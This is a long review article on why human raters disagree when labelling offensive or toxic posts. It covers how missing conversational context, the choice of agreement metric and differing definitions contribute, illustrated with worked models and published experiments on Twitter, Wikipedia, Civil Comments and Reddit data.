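# Missing context as a source of disagreement about offensive text

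## How offensive text is labelled and what a rater is not told

Offensive-language labelling means reading messages and marking those that insult, abuse or degrade someone. Social media companies, researchers and developers of moderation software depend on these labels, but the people who make them often disagree, partly because they usually read each message without the messages around it. For example, the tweet "I'm f***ing hanging up now", followed by the word "click", looks like someone losing their temper. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, print the tweet before it, in which another user rehearses a sweary phone call about an unanswered email and asks for luck. The reply jokingly plays the person who picks up the phone.

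A rater (many researchers write "annotator") who sees only a reply has to guess the rest of the exchange, and two raters may guess differently. If they saw the whole exchange, they might agree. Other disagreements would remain, because people also differ in how much swearing or mockery they will accept. Both kinds of disagreement look the same in a dataset, as one vote for "offensive" and one against. Telling them apart takes experiments that supply the missing facts, and their results depend a good deal on how the labelling was set up and how the researchers measured agreement.

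### How a labelling task runs

Labelling starts with choosing which messages to show raters. Abuse is rare, making up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the label, according to Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. Raters given a purely random sample would spend most of their time on harmless text, so many teams search for likely cases. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, offensive or abusive text and found that 73 used keywords, 26 collected messages sent to pages or accounts where abuse was likely, and 25 collected the posts of particular users.

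How texts are collected largely determines how common offensive items are in a dataset. Davidson and co-workers built their 2017 collection of tweets using a lexicon of hate terms, and *Beyond Toxic* (2023) reports that 77.4% of it is offensive, 5.8% is hate speech and 16.8% is neither. Civil Comments is an archive of reader comments from news sites. Yue and Vance (2026) analysed 1.25 million of these comments in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, and 7.6% of those count as toxic. Some measures of agreement are strongly affected by how common offensive items are.

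The guidelines that raters receive can be prescriptive or descriptive, a distinction that Wang and colleagues take from Röttger and co-workers (2022). Prescriptive guidelines set one definition for every rater to apply, so a split vote means that somebody made an error. Descriptive guidelines ask raters for their own view, so a split vote is part of the result. *Beyond Toxic* describes a descriptive dataset, whose raters had to pick out comments "that they personally found toxic". For 23 of the 135 datasets in the survey, the creators report no definition.

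Some projects also plant test items with known answers. Menini and colleagues used one tweet in five as a test item. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native speakers labelled each tweet, and a rater who missed the planted examples had to redo the whole batch. Such checks catch careless work, but they may also pull raters towards the designers' reading. If so, some of the agreement in the final data is there because the project selected for it.

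Most items get several raters. Founta and colleagues collected five judgments per tweet, and Menini and colleagues collected three. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, asked two people and added a third when they differed on any part of a three-part label, which happened for about 40% of tweets. To reduce the votes to a single label, Wang and colleagues found that 48 datasets take the majority, 27 bring in further raters and eight settle disputes in meetings. Nine drop the items on which raters disagreed, which removes the cases needed to study disagreement.

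A majority label doesn't show how many raters chose it. In the 80,000 tweets of Founta and colleagues, at least four of the five raters agreed on 55.9% of items, three agreed on 36.6%, and the winning label had two votes on the remaining 7.5%. Civil Comments records the share of raters who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", so four votes out of five give a score of 0.8. Shares are harder to compare when the number of raters varies. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, found items with three raters and items with thousands in one such dataset. One vote out of three gives a score of 0.33 there, while a hundred votes out of a thousand give 0.1.

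The labels are used to train and test the classifiers that flag posts for moderators. Social scientists also use such classifiers to measure how hostile online conversation is, and most of that work relied on Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Yue and Vance report that Perspective stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year, and that large language models are taking over the measuring. These models are still judged against human labels. Yue and Vance compared seven of them with the Civil Comments votes, which came from raters who never saw the comment that each post answered, so the votes don't take that context into account.

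### Offensive, toxic, abusive and hateful

Researchers often use these four words as if they were interchangeable, but a rater needs different facts to apply each of them.

Zampieri and colleagues count a post as offensive if it contains a targeted insult or threat, open or veiled, or any profanity. One of their examples is a tweet in capitals that celebrates the end of somebody's worst experience, which they label offensive because of a single swear word. A rater can apply the profanity part of this rule with a word list. The phone-call joke stays offensive under it, however well the rater knows the two users. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* defines "offensive" more narrowly, as abusive, profane or insulting language that does not target a protected group. This makes hate speech a separate category, whereas Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate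 speech detection*, treat it as part of both offensive and abusive language. Because of these differing definitions, two datasets can have different rates of "offensive" text even when the text itself does not differ.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) repeats the usual definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Because the definition depends on how people react, a rater has to imagine who is in the discussion and what they are used to.

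Abusive language overlaps heavily with offensive language, and Yin and Zubiaga locate the difference in intention, which a reader can only infer. Ordinary raters have trouble telling the two apart. Founta and colleagues gave raters definitions of both terms, along with aggressive, hateful and cyberbullying, but the votes for "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" overlapped so much that the team merged the three into "abusive". Raters then agreed far more often, though the researchers note that the task had also become simpler. The team also dropped cyberbullying, which hardly anyone chose and whose definition requires repeated behaviour that a rater cannot see in a single tweet.

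*AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, defines hate speech as public speech that expresses hate or encourages violence towards a person or group on the basis of a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. To apply this definition, a rater has to know which group the target belongs to and judge whether the hostility is about that. Its annotation guidelines also define neutral language as free of "any bad language", so no label fits friendly swearing.

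How much a missing fact matters depends partly on how offensive text is defined. If raters label text by the words it contains, context is nearly irrelevant, and high agreement is weak evidence that they understood the messages in the same way.

### The facts that are usually missing

Context consists of facts about the act of speaking that the words do not state, most obviously who the speaker is. Arhin and colleagues relabelled 100 texts from each of three datasets and added a separate question about whether the text would still be offensive if its author belonged to the group it mentions. Most forms do not include this question. Raters also usually do not know who the addressee is, or whether the two people are friends, strangers or enemies.

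Most datasets also leave out earlier messages. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks like a threat until one reads the parent comment (the comment it replies to), a question about the title of a film. Menini and colleagues add more ordinary cases, such as a pronoun that refers to something earlier in the thread, or a message that its author split across several tweets.

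Text rarely conveys tone of voice. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) discusses a comment that congratulates someone on "another great 'zinger'" and calls him an amusing fellow. One rater may read it as harassment, and another as dry but polite humour. Venue also matters. Xenos and colleagues point out that audiences applaud an actor in a play about a murder for lines that might be criminal elsewhere, and that a comedian may provoke the audience, whereas bouncers remove a heckler.

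A rater may also not know when a message was written or what events lie behind it. In another tweet from Menini and colleagues' collection, the writer calls "those damn victims" the worst and mimes shaking a fist. The tweet replies to a news item about a Penn State trustee's sympathy for the victims of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach convicted of sexually abusing children. The writer is sarcastically mocking the trustee, but a rater who had the parent tweet and had never heard of the case might still miss the sarcasm.

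Researchers leave out some of this information on purpose. Zampieri and colleagues stored no user data or tweet identifiers and replaced user names and links with placeholders, which protects privacy but leaves nobody able to find the conversations again. Cost also plays a part. Xenos and colleagues note that showing context on a crowdsourcing platform is slow and expensive, and that it is hard to be sure a rater has read it. Other context is lost over time. Founta and colleagues kept tweet identifiers, and in 2019 Menini and colleagues used them to look for the original threads. They recovered 55% of the non-abusive tweets but only about 38% of the abusive or hateful ones, because users had deleted tweets and Twitter had suspended accounts. After they removed duplicates and tweets with nothing before them, 8,018 remained. The abusive tweets that researchers can still read in context may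 well be milder than the ones that disappeared.

Some labelling forms include an option for raters who cannot tell whether a text is offensive. Civil Comments offered "hard to say", and Arhin and colleagues offered "undecided", partly for what they call contextless samples, such as the bare phrase "why Arabs lose wars". Raters seldom choose these options. In Arhin and colleagues' study, "undecided" was the majority label for at most three of the 100 texts from any one dataset. When Xenos and colleagues had 10,000 Civil Comments posts relabelled with the parent comment shown, only 71 received any "unsure" votes. When raters do pick a side, their votes do not record what they assumed in order to decide.

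### How to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the simplest measure. For each item, take every pair of raters and count the share of pairs that gave the same label. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-label items, so researchers usually correct for chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance.

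Free-marginal kappa assumes that a rater who guesses picks every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is always 50%, and kappa equals twice the raw agreement minus one. Menini and colleagues report raw agreement of 85.6% and a kappa of 0.713 for the round in which raters saw the conversation. Xenos and colleagues report raw agreement of 92% and a kappa of about 0.84.

Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from how often raters used each label. If a share *p* of all labels is "offensive", two raters who guess at that rate agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two unordered labels and a large dataset, it is almost identical to pi. It can also be used with missing votes and ordered scales. In *Explain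 the Flag* (2026), for instance, "no", "unsure" and "yes" count as 0, 0.5 and 1, so a disagreement between "unsure" and "yes" weighs a quarter as much as one between "no" and "yes".

Agreement coefficients that use label frequencies can be misleading. Suppose two raters label each of 1,000 items and agree on 856 of them. In the table, only the frequency of the offensive label varies.

| | 18.4% of labels are "offensive" | 10% of labels are "offensive" |
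|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "offensive" | 112 items | 28 items |
| The raters split | 144 items | 144 items |
| Both say "not offensive" | 744 items | 828 items |
| Raw agreement | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chance agreement from label frequencies | 70% | 82% |
| Scott's pi | 0.52 | 0.20 |

Raters disagree equally often in both columns, yet pi falls by more than half. The two frequencies are realistic. Menini and colleagues found that 18.4% of tweets had an abusive majority label when raters saw them alone, and 10% when raters saw the conversation. The table only illustrates what could happen to a coefficient. It does not reconstruct their data, because those percentages are shares of tweets rather than of individual votes, and the researchers reported raw agreement only for the round that showed the conversation. Still, context that makes fewer items look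 offensive can lower pi or alpha even when raters agree just as often as before.

The lower figure reflects a real drop in agreement about which items are offensive. When one rater in the left-hand column says "offensive", the other agrees 61% of the time, compared with 28% in the right-hand column. This matters for a moderator who removes posts on the strength of one person's vote. Raw agreement is the right measure of how often two people disagree.

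Verbal scales make the confusion worse. Dutta and colleagues use the common one by Landis and Koch, which labels 0.71 "substantial" agreement, 0.52 "moderate" and 0.20 "slight", so the same 856 matching pairs could be described in any of the three ways. They obtain an alpha-type coefficient of 0.136, or "slight" agreement, for the original toxicity ratings in Civil Comments. On a two-label task where 8% of labels were "toxic", that coefficient would still mean raters agreed on about 87% of pairs.

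An agreement coefficient also doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Yue and Vance prove that an automatic labeller with a kappa of 0.9 against human labels could still make toxicity appear to rise by 1.65 percentage points with each level of reply, or to fall by 1.30.

An easy remedy for the prevalence problem is to report how often raters disagreed alongside the coefficient. *Explain the Flag* reports alpha and the share of texts on which at least one rater said "yes" and another "no": 0.54 and 29% for English, 0.65 and 22% for Greek, 0.74 and 10% for French. Readers can't work out how often the raters agreed from pi or alpha alone. For a two-label task, however, they can calculate all the coefficients above from the raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

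## How a missing fact can produce disagreement, and what a test has to show

Supplying the missing facts may reduce disagreement among raters. The size of the reduction depends on how their guesses about those facts combine with their views of what is acceptable, as a simple model shows.

### Guesses, standards and slips

In the model, a rater guesses the situation behind the text, then applies a standard, which is a rule that assigns a label to each situation. Two raters may give different labels because they guessed differently, because they hold different standards, or because one was careless.

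A disagreement is interpretive when raters assume different facts about what someone said or meant, and normative when they assume the same facts but still differ on whether the text is offensive. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, has a similar category of "conditional" disagreements, which follow directly from another disagreement.

An item is underspecified if it fits two or more situations that the same rater would label differently. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that the same text can be ambiguous under one version of a task and clear under another.

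Raters may guess at missing context without intending to, but they are often aware of it. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites recent work in which raters knew that their assumptions affected their labels and sometimes asked for more context.

Suppose raters see the reply "Shut up, you idiot" with nothing to show who wrote it. Of these raters, 20% would call it offensive whoever said it, 20% never would, and 60% would only if the speaker were hostile. Half of each group guesses that the speaker is hostile. The 20% who always object and half of the 60% then vote "offensive", which makes 50% in all.

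If *p* is the share of "offensive" votes in a large pool of raters, the chance that two of them disagree is:

pairwise disagreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.5 this comes to 50%, the highest possible value for two labels. If every rater learns that the speaker is a friend, only the 20% who always object still vote "offensive", and pairwise disagreement falls to 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. If they learn instead that the speaker is hostile, 80% vote "offensive" and the figure is again 32%. Either way, context removes 18 of the 50 points, or 36% of the disagreement. The remaining 32 points are residual disagreement, all of it normative in this example.

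Sorting the pairs of raters by their standards shows where the 18 points come from.

| Standards of the two raters | Share of all pairs | Pairs that disagree without context | Pairs that disagree when the speaker is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both depend on the speaker | 36% | 18% | 0% |
| One always objects, one depends on the speaker | 24% | 12% | 24% |
| One never objects, one depends on the speaker | 24% | 12% | 0% |
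| One always objects, one never does | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Both always object, or both never do | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 32% |

The net reduction equals the disagreement among raters who already shared a standard that depends on the speaker. The other changes cancel out, because these raters stop disagreeing with people who never object but disagree more often with people who always object.

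The 36% depends on the numbers assumed. When guesses split evenly and the two extremes are equally common, context removes a fraction of the disagreement equal to the square of the share of raters whose label depends on the speaker (0.6² = 0.36). For context to remove half the disagreement, that share would have to be about 71%.

Careless labeling further reduces how much disagreement context removes. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), whose study Xu and Jurgens cite, found that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If all of that inconsistency came from random slips between two labels, each rater would slip about 15% of the time. Adding slips at that rate to the example leaves disagreement at 50% without context and raises it from 32% to 41% with context, so context would remove only 18% of it. The true slip rate is probably lower, since a rater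 who sees an underspecified item twice may guess differently the second time. Even so, researchers can't assume that all the disagreement remaining after context is added reflects different standards.

### Disputes that dissolve

Philosophers have studied a related kind of disagreement. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, retells a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. A group of people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees on how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

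On one common account, which Chalmers considers useful but too narrow, a dispute is verbal if the two sides take the same sentence to express different propositions and would agree about both. Raters who guess differently about who sent a message are in much the same position. One means that the message would be fine from a friend, the other means that it would be offensive from an enemy, and each would accept the other's claim.

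Unlike the people arguing about the squirrel, who know the facts and need to clarify a phrase, the raters need to clarify which situation they are labelling. They could do that without learning who the speaker was, by giving one label for a friendly speaker and another for a hostile one. Arhin and colleagues asked for a conditional label like this when they also asked whether a text would still be offensive if its author belonged to the group it mentions.

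Chalmers also proposes a check, the "method of elimination", in which people stop using the disputed word and look for a disagreement they can still state. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck, so their dispute is about more than words. Raters could likewise drop "offensive" and say whether the speaker meant to hurt the addressee, whether the addressee would mind, and whether a moderator should remove the post. If they differ about the speaker's intention, at least part of their disagreement is interpretive.

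If they agree on all of these questions, they may be using "offensive" differently, one for any swearing and the other only for insults. They could settle that with a clearer definition but not with information about the speaker. The "standards" in the model therefore include differences over the meaning of a word as well as over values. Chalmers calls such mixtures partly verbal disputes. He also notes that disputes about words can matter in practice, for example when a court must decide what counts as murder. Likewise, a moderator's decision about what counts as offensive determines whether a post stays up.

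Clarification doesn't resolve every dispute. A Kantian and a consequentialist might agree on all the nonmoral facts about an action and still disagree about whether it was right. Chalmers thinks this is probably a real disagreement at "bedrock", where there are no more basic terms to explain it in. He doesn't discuss offensive language, but if some judgments of offensiveness are moral judgments of this kind, raters could know everything about a conversation and still disagree.

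### When context raises disagreement

Raters can also agree because they have all made the same guess. Suppose everyone who sees the message "Go back to bed, you muppet" without context assumes it is friendly. Of these raters, 10% object to any name-calling, 50% would never find "muppet" offensive, and 40% would object only if the speaker were hostile. Without context, 10% vote "offensive" and 18% of pairs of raters disagree. Then the raters learn that the speaker has been hounding the addressee all week. The 40% change their votes, so half the raters vote "offensive" and half of all pairs disagree.

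In this example, the 40% and the 50% had different standards from the start, but their votes didn't show it because both groups made the same assumption. The context revealed the difference without confusing anyone. High agreement on a message shown alone therefore doesn't prove that raters had all the facts they needed.

Suppose every item in a dataset resembles the muppet message. Under the model, context cannot raise average disagreement if the share of raters who guess "hostile" equals the share of messages whose speakers really are hostile. It can do so only if the guesses are wrong in a consistent direction. For example, if everyone assumes friendliness but one speaker in ten is hostile, context raises average disagreement from 18% to about 21%.

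In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied natural language inference, a task in which raters judge how likely one statement is to be true given another. In their main study, the ratings for about 20% of sentence pairs formed two sizeable clusters. The researchers accepted that raters might be filling in missing details differently, and ran a second experiment to test this. They expected disagreement to fall when raters had more context, but it rose.

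The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word, such as its opposite or a broader term. Raters judged the two words alone, the original and altered sentences, or a full paragraph together with the altered sentence. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The researchers also measured how much better several clusters fitted the ratings than one cluster did. This measure rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was only slightly higher for paragraphs, at 0.22.

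In one case, raters largely agreed that boating may or may not imply picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, the larger group decided the statement about picnicking was false, while a smaller group remained neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people with little context fall back on the same conventional default reading, much as everyone does with the muppet message. With a longer passage, people have more chances to infer what the writer means, and their inferences vary.

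The researchers call the study exploratory, partly because paragraphs take more effort to read and tired raters give noisier answers. They argue that noise would spread the ratings out without producing separate clusters. That is a reasonable defence of the increase from words to sentences, but the clustering measure barely changed from sentences to paragraphs, where the amount of reading increased most. The task also changed, since comparing "boating" with "picnicking" is different from comparing two sentences. Most importantly, the researchers used the text around each sentence as the paragraph, rather than choosing paragraphs that supplied the fact raters lacked.

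Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, supplied the missing information, and disagreement fell sharply. They gave nine crowdworkers ambiguous inference items, then versions rewritten to allow only one reading. For instance, the workers judged whether "John and Anna are married" contradicts the claim that they are not a couple. Four said it does and five were neutral. When the sentence said "married to each other", all nine saw a contradiction. Across the ambiguous items, rewriting raised agreement (Fleiss' kappa) from 0.12 to 0.67.

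This is good evidence that specifying the intended reading can remove most of a disagreement, but the conditions were favourable. Linguists had identified the items as ambiguous, and the same workers labelled both versions. Between the two rounds, the workers judged a list of possible readings, which made the purpose of the second round fairly obvious. Differences in values also matter less in judging inference than in judging offensiveness. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) report in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that, even for inference, no established method separates disagreements caused by ambiguity from those caused by unclear guidelines or raters' behaviour.

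### Label shift is not agreement

A label shift is a change in the average or majority label when researchers add context. It shows that the context affected at least some raters, but agreement may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The table applies the model to four cases.

| Always / never / only if hostile | Guess without context | Actual speaker | "Offensive" votes | Pairs that disagree |
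|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% / 60% | Evenly split | Friendly | 50% → 20% | 50% → 32% |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | Everyone guesses hostile | Friendly | 80% → 20% | 32% → 32% |
| 10% / 50% / 40% | Everyone guesses friendly | Hostile | 10% → 50% | 18% → 50% |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | Evenly split | Friendly for half the items, hostile for the rest | 50% → 50% | 50% → 32% |

The largest label shift in the table, from 80% to 20%, does not change the level of agreement. In the bottom row, the effects of friendly and hostile speakers cancel out, so the average label stays the same, but disagreement falls by more than a third.

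For a single item with two labels, the exact share of "offensive" votes determines how often raters disagree. Researchers lose this information when they publish only majority labels or an average over many items. With three raters, a change from 3–0 for "offensive" to 1–2 flips the majority and adds disagreement, while a change from 2–1 to 0–3 flips the majority and removes disagreement.

### What a good test needs

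To find out whether context makes raters agree, researchers need to have the same items labelled with and without it. If the items differ, one set may be easier to label. The raters in each group must also be comparable, which in practice means assigning them at random, because a stricter group would vote differently even if the context had no effect. Both groups should also get the same instructions. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* cites evidence that telling raters how their labels will be used can change their judgments of the same material.

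No rater should see an item twice. People who remember their first answer may stick to it for consistency, or change it because they can tell what the researchers are looking for.

Researchers should report both raw and chance-corrected agreement for each group, since context can change how common "offensive" votes are.

They also need proof that raters read the context, such as correct answers to a question about the earlier message. In the "idiot" example, suppose half the raters skip the note saying the speaker is friendly and keep guessing. Then 35% vote "offensive" and 45.5% of pairs disagree, so context removes 4.5 points instead of 18, a quarter of the full effect. Discarding raters who fail the check is risky if only the context group takes it, because the remaining raters in that group will be more careful than those in the other.

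In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) come close to this design for a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers to a vague question. They randomly assigned each evaluator to one setting and had three people judge each example. Evaluators who received context, such as the user's budget or expertise, had to check both answers against every item of it before choosing. When only the evaluators received the context, the share of judgments matching the majority rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points across three pairs of chatbots, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

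The only significant increase among human evaluators, 8.7 points, came when the chatbots had also received the context and had therefore written different answers, so it does not isolate the effect of context on the evaluators. The checking step, which ensured that evaluators used the context, also makes that effect hard to isolate because it gave them a checklist that the other group did not have, and a shared checklist could raise agreement by itself.

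A test needs a large sample to detect a small effect. If 100 items all resemble the "idiot" example and three raters in each group label each one, the measured change in pairwise disagreement has a standard error of about 4 points. A test of this size can detect a fall of 18 points but could easily miss a fall of 4. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take roughly 2,000 items.

Testing only the most disputed items creates another problem, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second measurement even if nothing has changed. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen (2023) measured ambiguity and disagreement separately, then used added context or discussion to reduce them. For the most uncertain 10% of online comments in a toxicity task, ambiguity fell by 25.7% and disagreement by 11.2%. To attribute such reductions to context, researchers need new votes on the same items without the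 added context.

Researchers can work out all the quantities in the model by showing the same text to three groups of raters. They tell one group that the speaker is friendly, another that the speaker is hostile, and the third nothing about the speaker. If 20% vote "offensive" when the speaker is friendly and 80% when the speaker is hostile, then 20% always object, 20% never do and 60% depend on the speaker, provided that nobody objects only when the speaker is friendly and raters rarely vote by mistake. If 50% of the third group vote "offensive", then half of those who depend on the speaker guessed that the speaker was hostile. However, a real message has only one speaker, so researchers have to invent at least one of the two versions, and raters may not find it believable.

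## Experiments that show raters the preceding conversation: how labels change

In four experiments published between 2020 and 2022, researchers collected labels for the same comments with and without the messages before them. For Wikipedia comments, raters who saw the earlier comment labeled more comments toxic. For comments from Twitter and news sites, raters who saw it were more lenient. For Reddit comments, many labels changed in both directions. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the comments. None of the four teams checked how many labels would have changed if new raters had repeated the task without context, so all the figures include some chance variation.

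### Comments chosen at random

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) drew 250 comments at random from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. One group of crowdworkers saw only the target comment. A second group, with no members in common, also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. Each group gave every comment three votes. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments (5.2%). With context, nine comments became toxic and four stopped being toxic, which raised the toxic share from 4.4% to 6.4%.

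One of the four comments reads, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" It looks abusive until you read the parent comment, whose author worries about how people might interpret a flame on top of a gay pride emblem. Context can also make apparent praise look offensive. The researchers' example is "Great argument!", written in reply to someone who had just called another editor inherently stupid.

The researchers report a statistically significant rise in toxicity, but the 13 changed labels are weak evidence of a direction. If context were equally likely to move a label either way, nine or more of 13 changes would go upwards about 13% of the time. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with context. Suppose 30% of readers would find each of 38 of the 250 comments toxic, whether or not they saw the parent. Two groups of three raters would then give different majority labels to about 13 of those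 38 by chance. The experiment also relied on few people, because the platform could supply only 19 workers for the group with context and 23 for the group without it.

A larger collection from the same study gives better evidence of whether context raises or lowers the number of toxic labels. Raters labelled 10,000 random talk-page comments without context and 10,000 others with it. They labelled 59 comments (0.6%) toxic in the first set and 151 (1.5%) in the second. The two sets contained different comments, but the rates in random samples of this size would very rarely differ so much by chance.

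The raters and their task also differed. In early trials, workers who saw more of the thread tended to ignore all of it, so the researchers added a question about whether the parent comment was less, more or equally toxic. This makes people read the parent comment, but it may also make them more alert to toxicity, which could explain some of the increase.

Several of the same researchers found the opposite shift in comments from news sites. In 2021, Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 random posts from Civil Comments, each already labelled by about ten raters who had not seen the parent comment. They paid five new raters to label each post with the parent visible. The share of raters who called a post toxic fell for 24.3% of posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest.

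Labels for some posts changed a lot. In one post, the writer asks whether the person addressed is "revealing your innate bigotry and racism". Of the raters who saw it alone, 70% called it toxic, but none did when shown that it answered a complaint about newcomers who had "destroyed the environment in their country". In the other direction, the share of raters who called "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic rose from 37% to 80% when they saw that the parent comment called a man named Don predictable.

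Most changes were much smaller. When the researchers converted each score to a yes-or-no label, 94.7% of posts kept the same label. Many of the small changes may be noise, because ten raters and five raters rarely produce identical scores. For example, one vote in ten gives a score of 0.1, which five raters cannot produce.

The unequal group sizes also make a post's toxicity score more likely to fall than rise when context is added. Suppose one reader in 20 would call a post toxic, with or without the parent comment. The ten raters who didn't see the parent comment are more likely than the five who did to include someone who objects, so the score with context would be lower for 31% of such posts and higher for 21%. At other rates of objection, chance could produce up to about two falls for every rise. Xenos and colleagues found 2.5 falls for every rise, which suggests that some of the shift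 towards leniency is real. However, the two sets of votes came from different projects, and the newer raters may have been more tolerant.

### Collections with more abuse

Random samples contain few offensive comments, so they offer few chances to see raters change their minds about one. Menini and colleagues (2021) used a Twitter collection in which nearly a third of the messages had originally been labelled abusive or hateful. Raters labelled the 8,018 tweets whose threads could still be retrieved, with all the retrieved messages visible. About three months later, the same pool of raters labelled the tweets without the threads.

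The majority label was abusive for 1,472 tweets when raters saw them without context and for 800 when they saw the preceding conversation, a drop of 46%. At least 672 labels therefore changed, since any tweets that became abusive in context would have offset part of the drop. In one example, a user agrees that "b****es hate that", which looks like contempt for women when read alone. In the tweet before it, someone jokes about giving up the word "b****es" "sometime" next week.

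Using the same pool of workers reduces the risk that one group was stricter than the other, but some workers may have seen the same tweet twice. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would remember their answers after three months. If some raters did remember a thread, they would have used it when they later saw the tweet alone, making the effect of context look smaller than it was.

The original labels for these tweets show why it was worth collecting both sets of labels again. The first raters labelled 1,931 of the 8,018 tweets abusive or hateful. New raters with new instructions labelled 1,472 that way, a fall of 24%, though neither group saw any context. Xenos and colleagues used existing votes for their comparison, so their result may include a shift of this kind.

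Context also weakened the correlation between containing a profanity and being labelled abusive. Menini and colleagues measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation for two yes-or-no variables, which was 0.77 when raters saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. Phi tends to fall when one of the labels becomes rarer, so part of this drop is due simply to there being fewer abusive labels. If raters had withdrawn 46% of their abusive labels at random, phi would have fallen to about 0.54. Because it fell further, raters must have withdrawn a larger share of those labels from tweets with profanities than from tweets without, or added some to tweets without profanities.

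Labels given in context were also harder for the classifiers of the time to learn. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, scored 0.89 out of 1 at predicting the labels for isolated tweets, and about 0.76 at predicting the labels that raters gave in context, with that context included in its input. The gap remained when the researchers equalized the number of abusive tweets in the two datasets. This fits the idea that people who see a message alone rely heavily on its vocabulary, a pattern that a classifier can easily learn.

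Menini and colleagues observe that raters found fewer tweets abusive as the thread grew longer. Their counts support a weaker conclusion.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Tweets | Abusive when shown alone | Abusive with context | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,493 | 699 (20.0%) | 404 (11.6%) | 42% |
| 2 to 5 | 3,355 | 608 (18.1%) | 324 (9.7%) | 47% |
| 6 or more | 1,170 | 165 (14.1%) | 72 (6.2%) | 56% |

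Tweets from longer threads received fewer abusive labels even when raters saw none of the thread. Showing the thread lowered the share of abusive labels by about eight percentage points in every row, so the relative fall is larger for longer threads. The rows also contain different conversations. People who exchange seven consecutive tweets may be friends more often than people who exchange two. Their friendship would then explain the leniency, and one earlier tweet might have been enough to reveal it. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to show different raters different amounts of the same thread.

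The largest label changes appear in a study of Reddit comments. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, searched for comments that contained words from two lists of hateful terms. They collected each comment (the target) with the comment it answered (the parent) and the replies to it, which gave 6,846 pairs of parent and target. Raters labelled the target as hate, neutral, or "counter-hate", meaning that its author challenges or condemns hate in another comment. One group of 375 people saw the parent first and had to wait a few seconds before they could reveal the target. A separate group of 299 saw only the target.

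According to the paper's abstract, judgments change for most comments, but the conclusion gives the figure as 38.3%. The results support the lower figure. In the table comparing the two sets of labels, each row adds up to 100% of the comments that received a given label when raters saw the parent comment. Multiplying each row by that label's share of all comments converts its percentages to shares of all comments.

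| | Hate without parent | Counter-hate without parent | Neutral without parent | Total with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with parent | 16% | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| Counter-hate with parent | 4% | 6% | 13% | 23% |
| Neutral with parent | 5% | 4% | 40% | 49% |
| Total without parent | 25% | 12% | 63% | 100% |

Labels given with and without the parent comment differ for 38% of comments. Of the comments that raters labelled "hate" when they saw the parent, 34.2% had been labelled neutral without it. For "counter-hate", the share was 55.1%. The paper's text reverses the direction of these changes, stating that 34.2% of "hate" comments and 55.1% of "counter-hate" comments become neutral when raters see the parent. Context reduced the share of neutral labels from about 63% to 49%.

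Raters who saw only the reply "Found the short guy!" had no reason to object to it. In the parent comment, a man of average height tells tall passengers to pay for a better seat, and raters who also saw that comment labelled the reply as hate. Raters who saw only "You're a sick person" called it hate, but those who saw that it answered a jibe about incest porn called it counter-hate.

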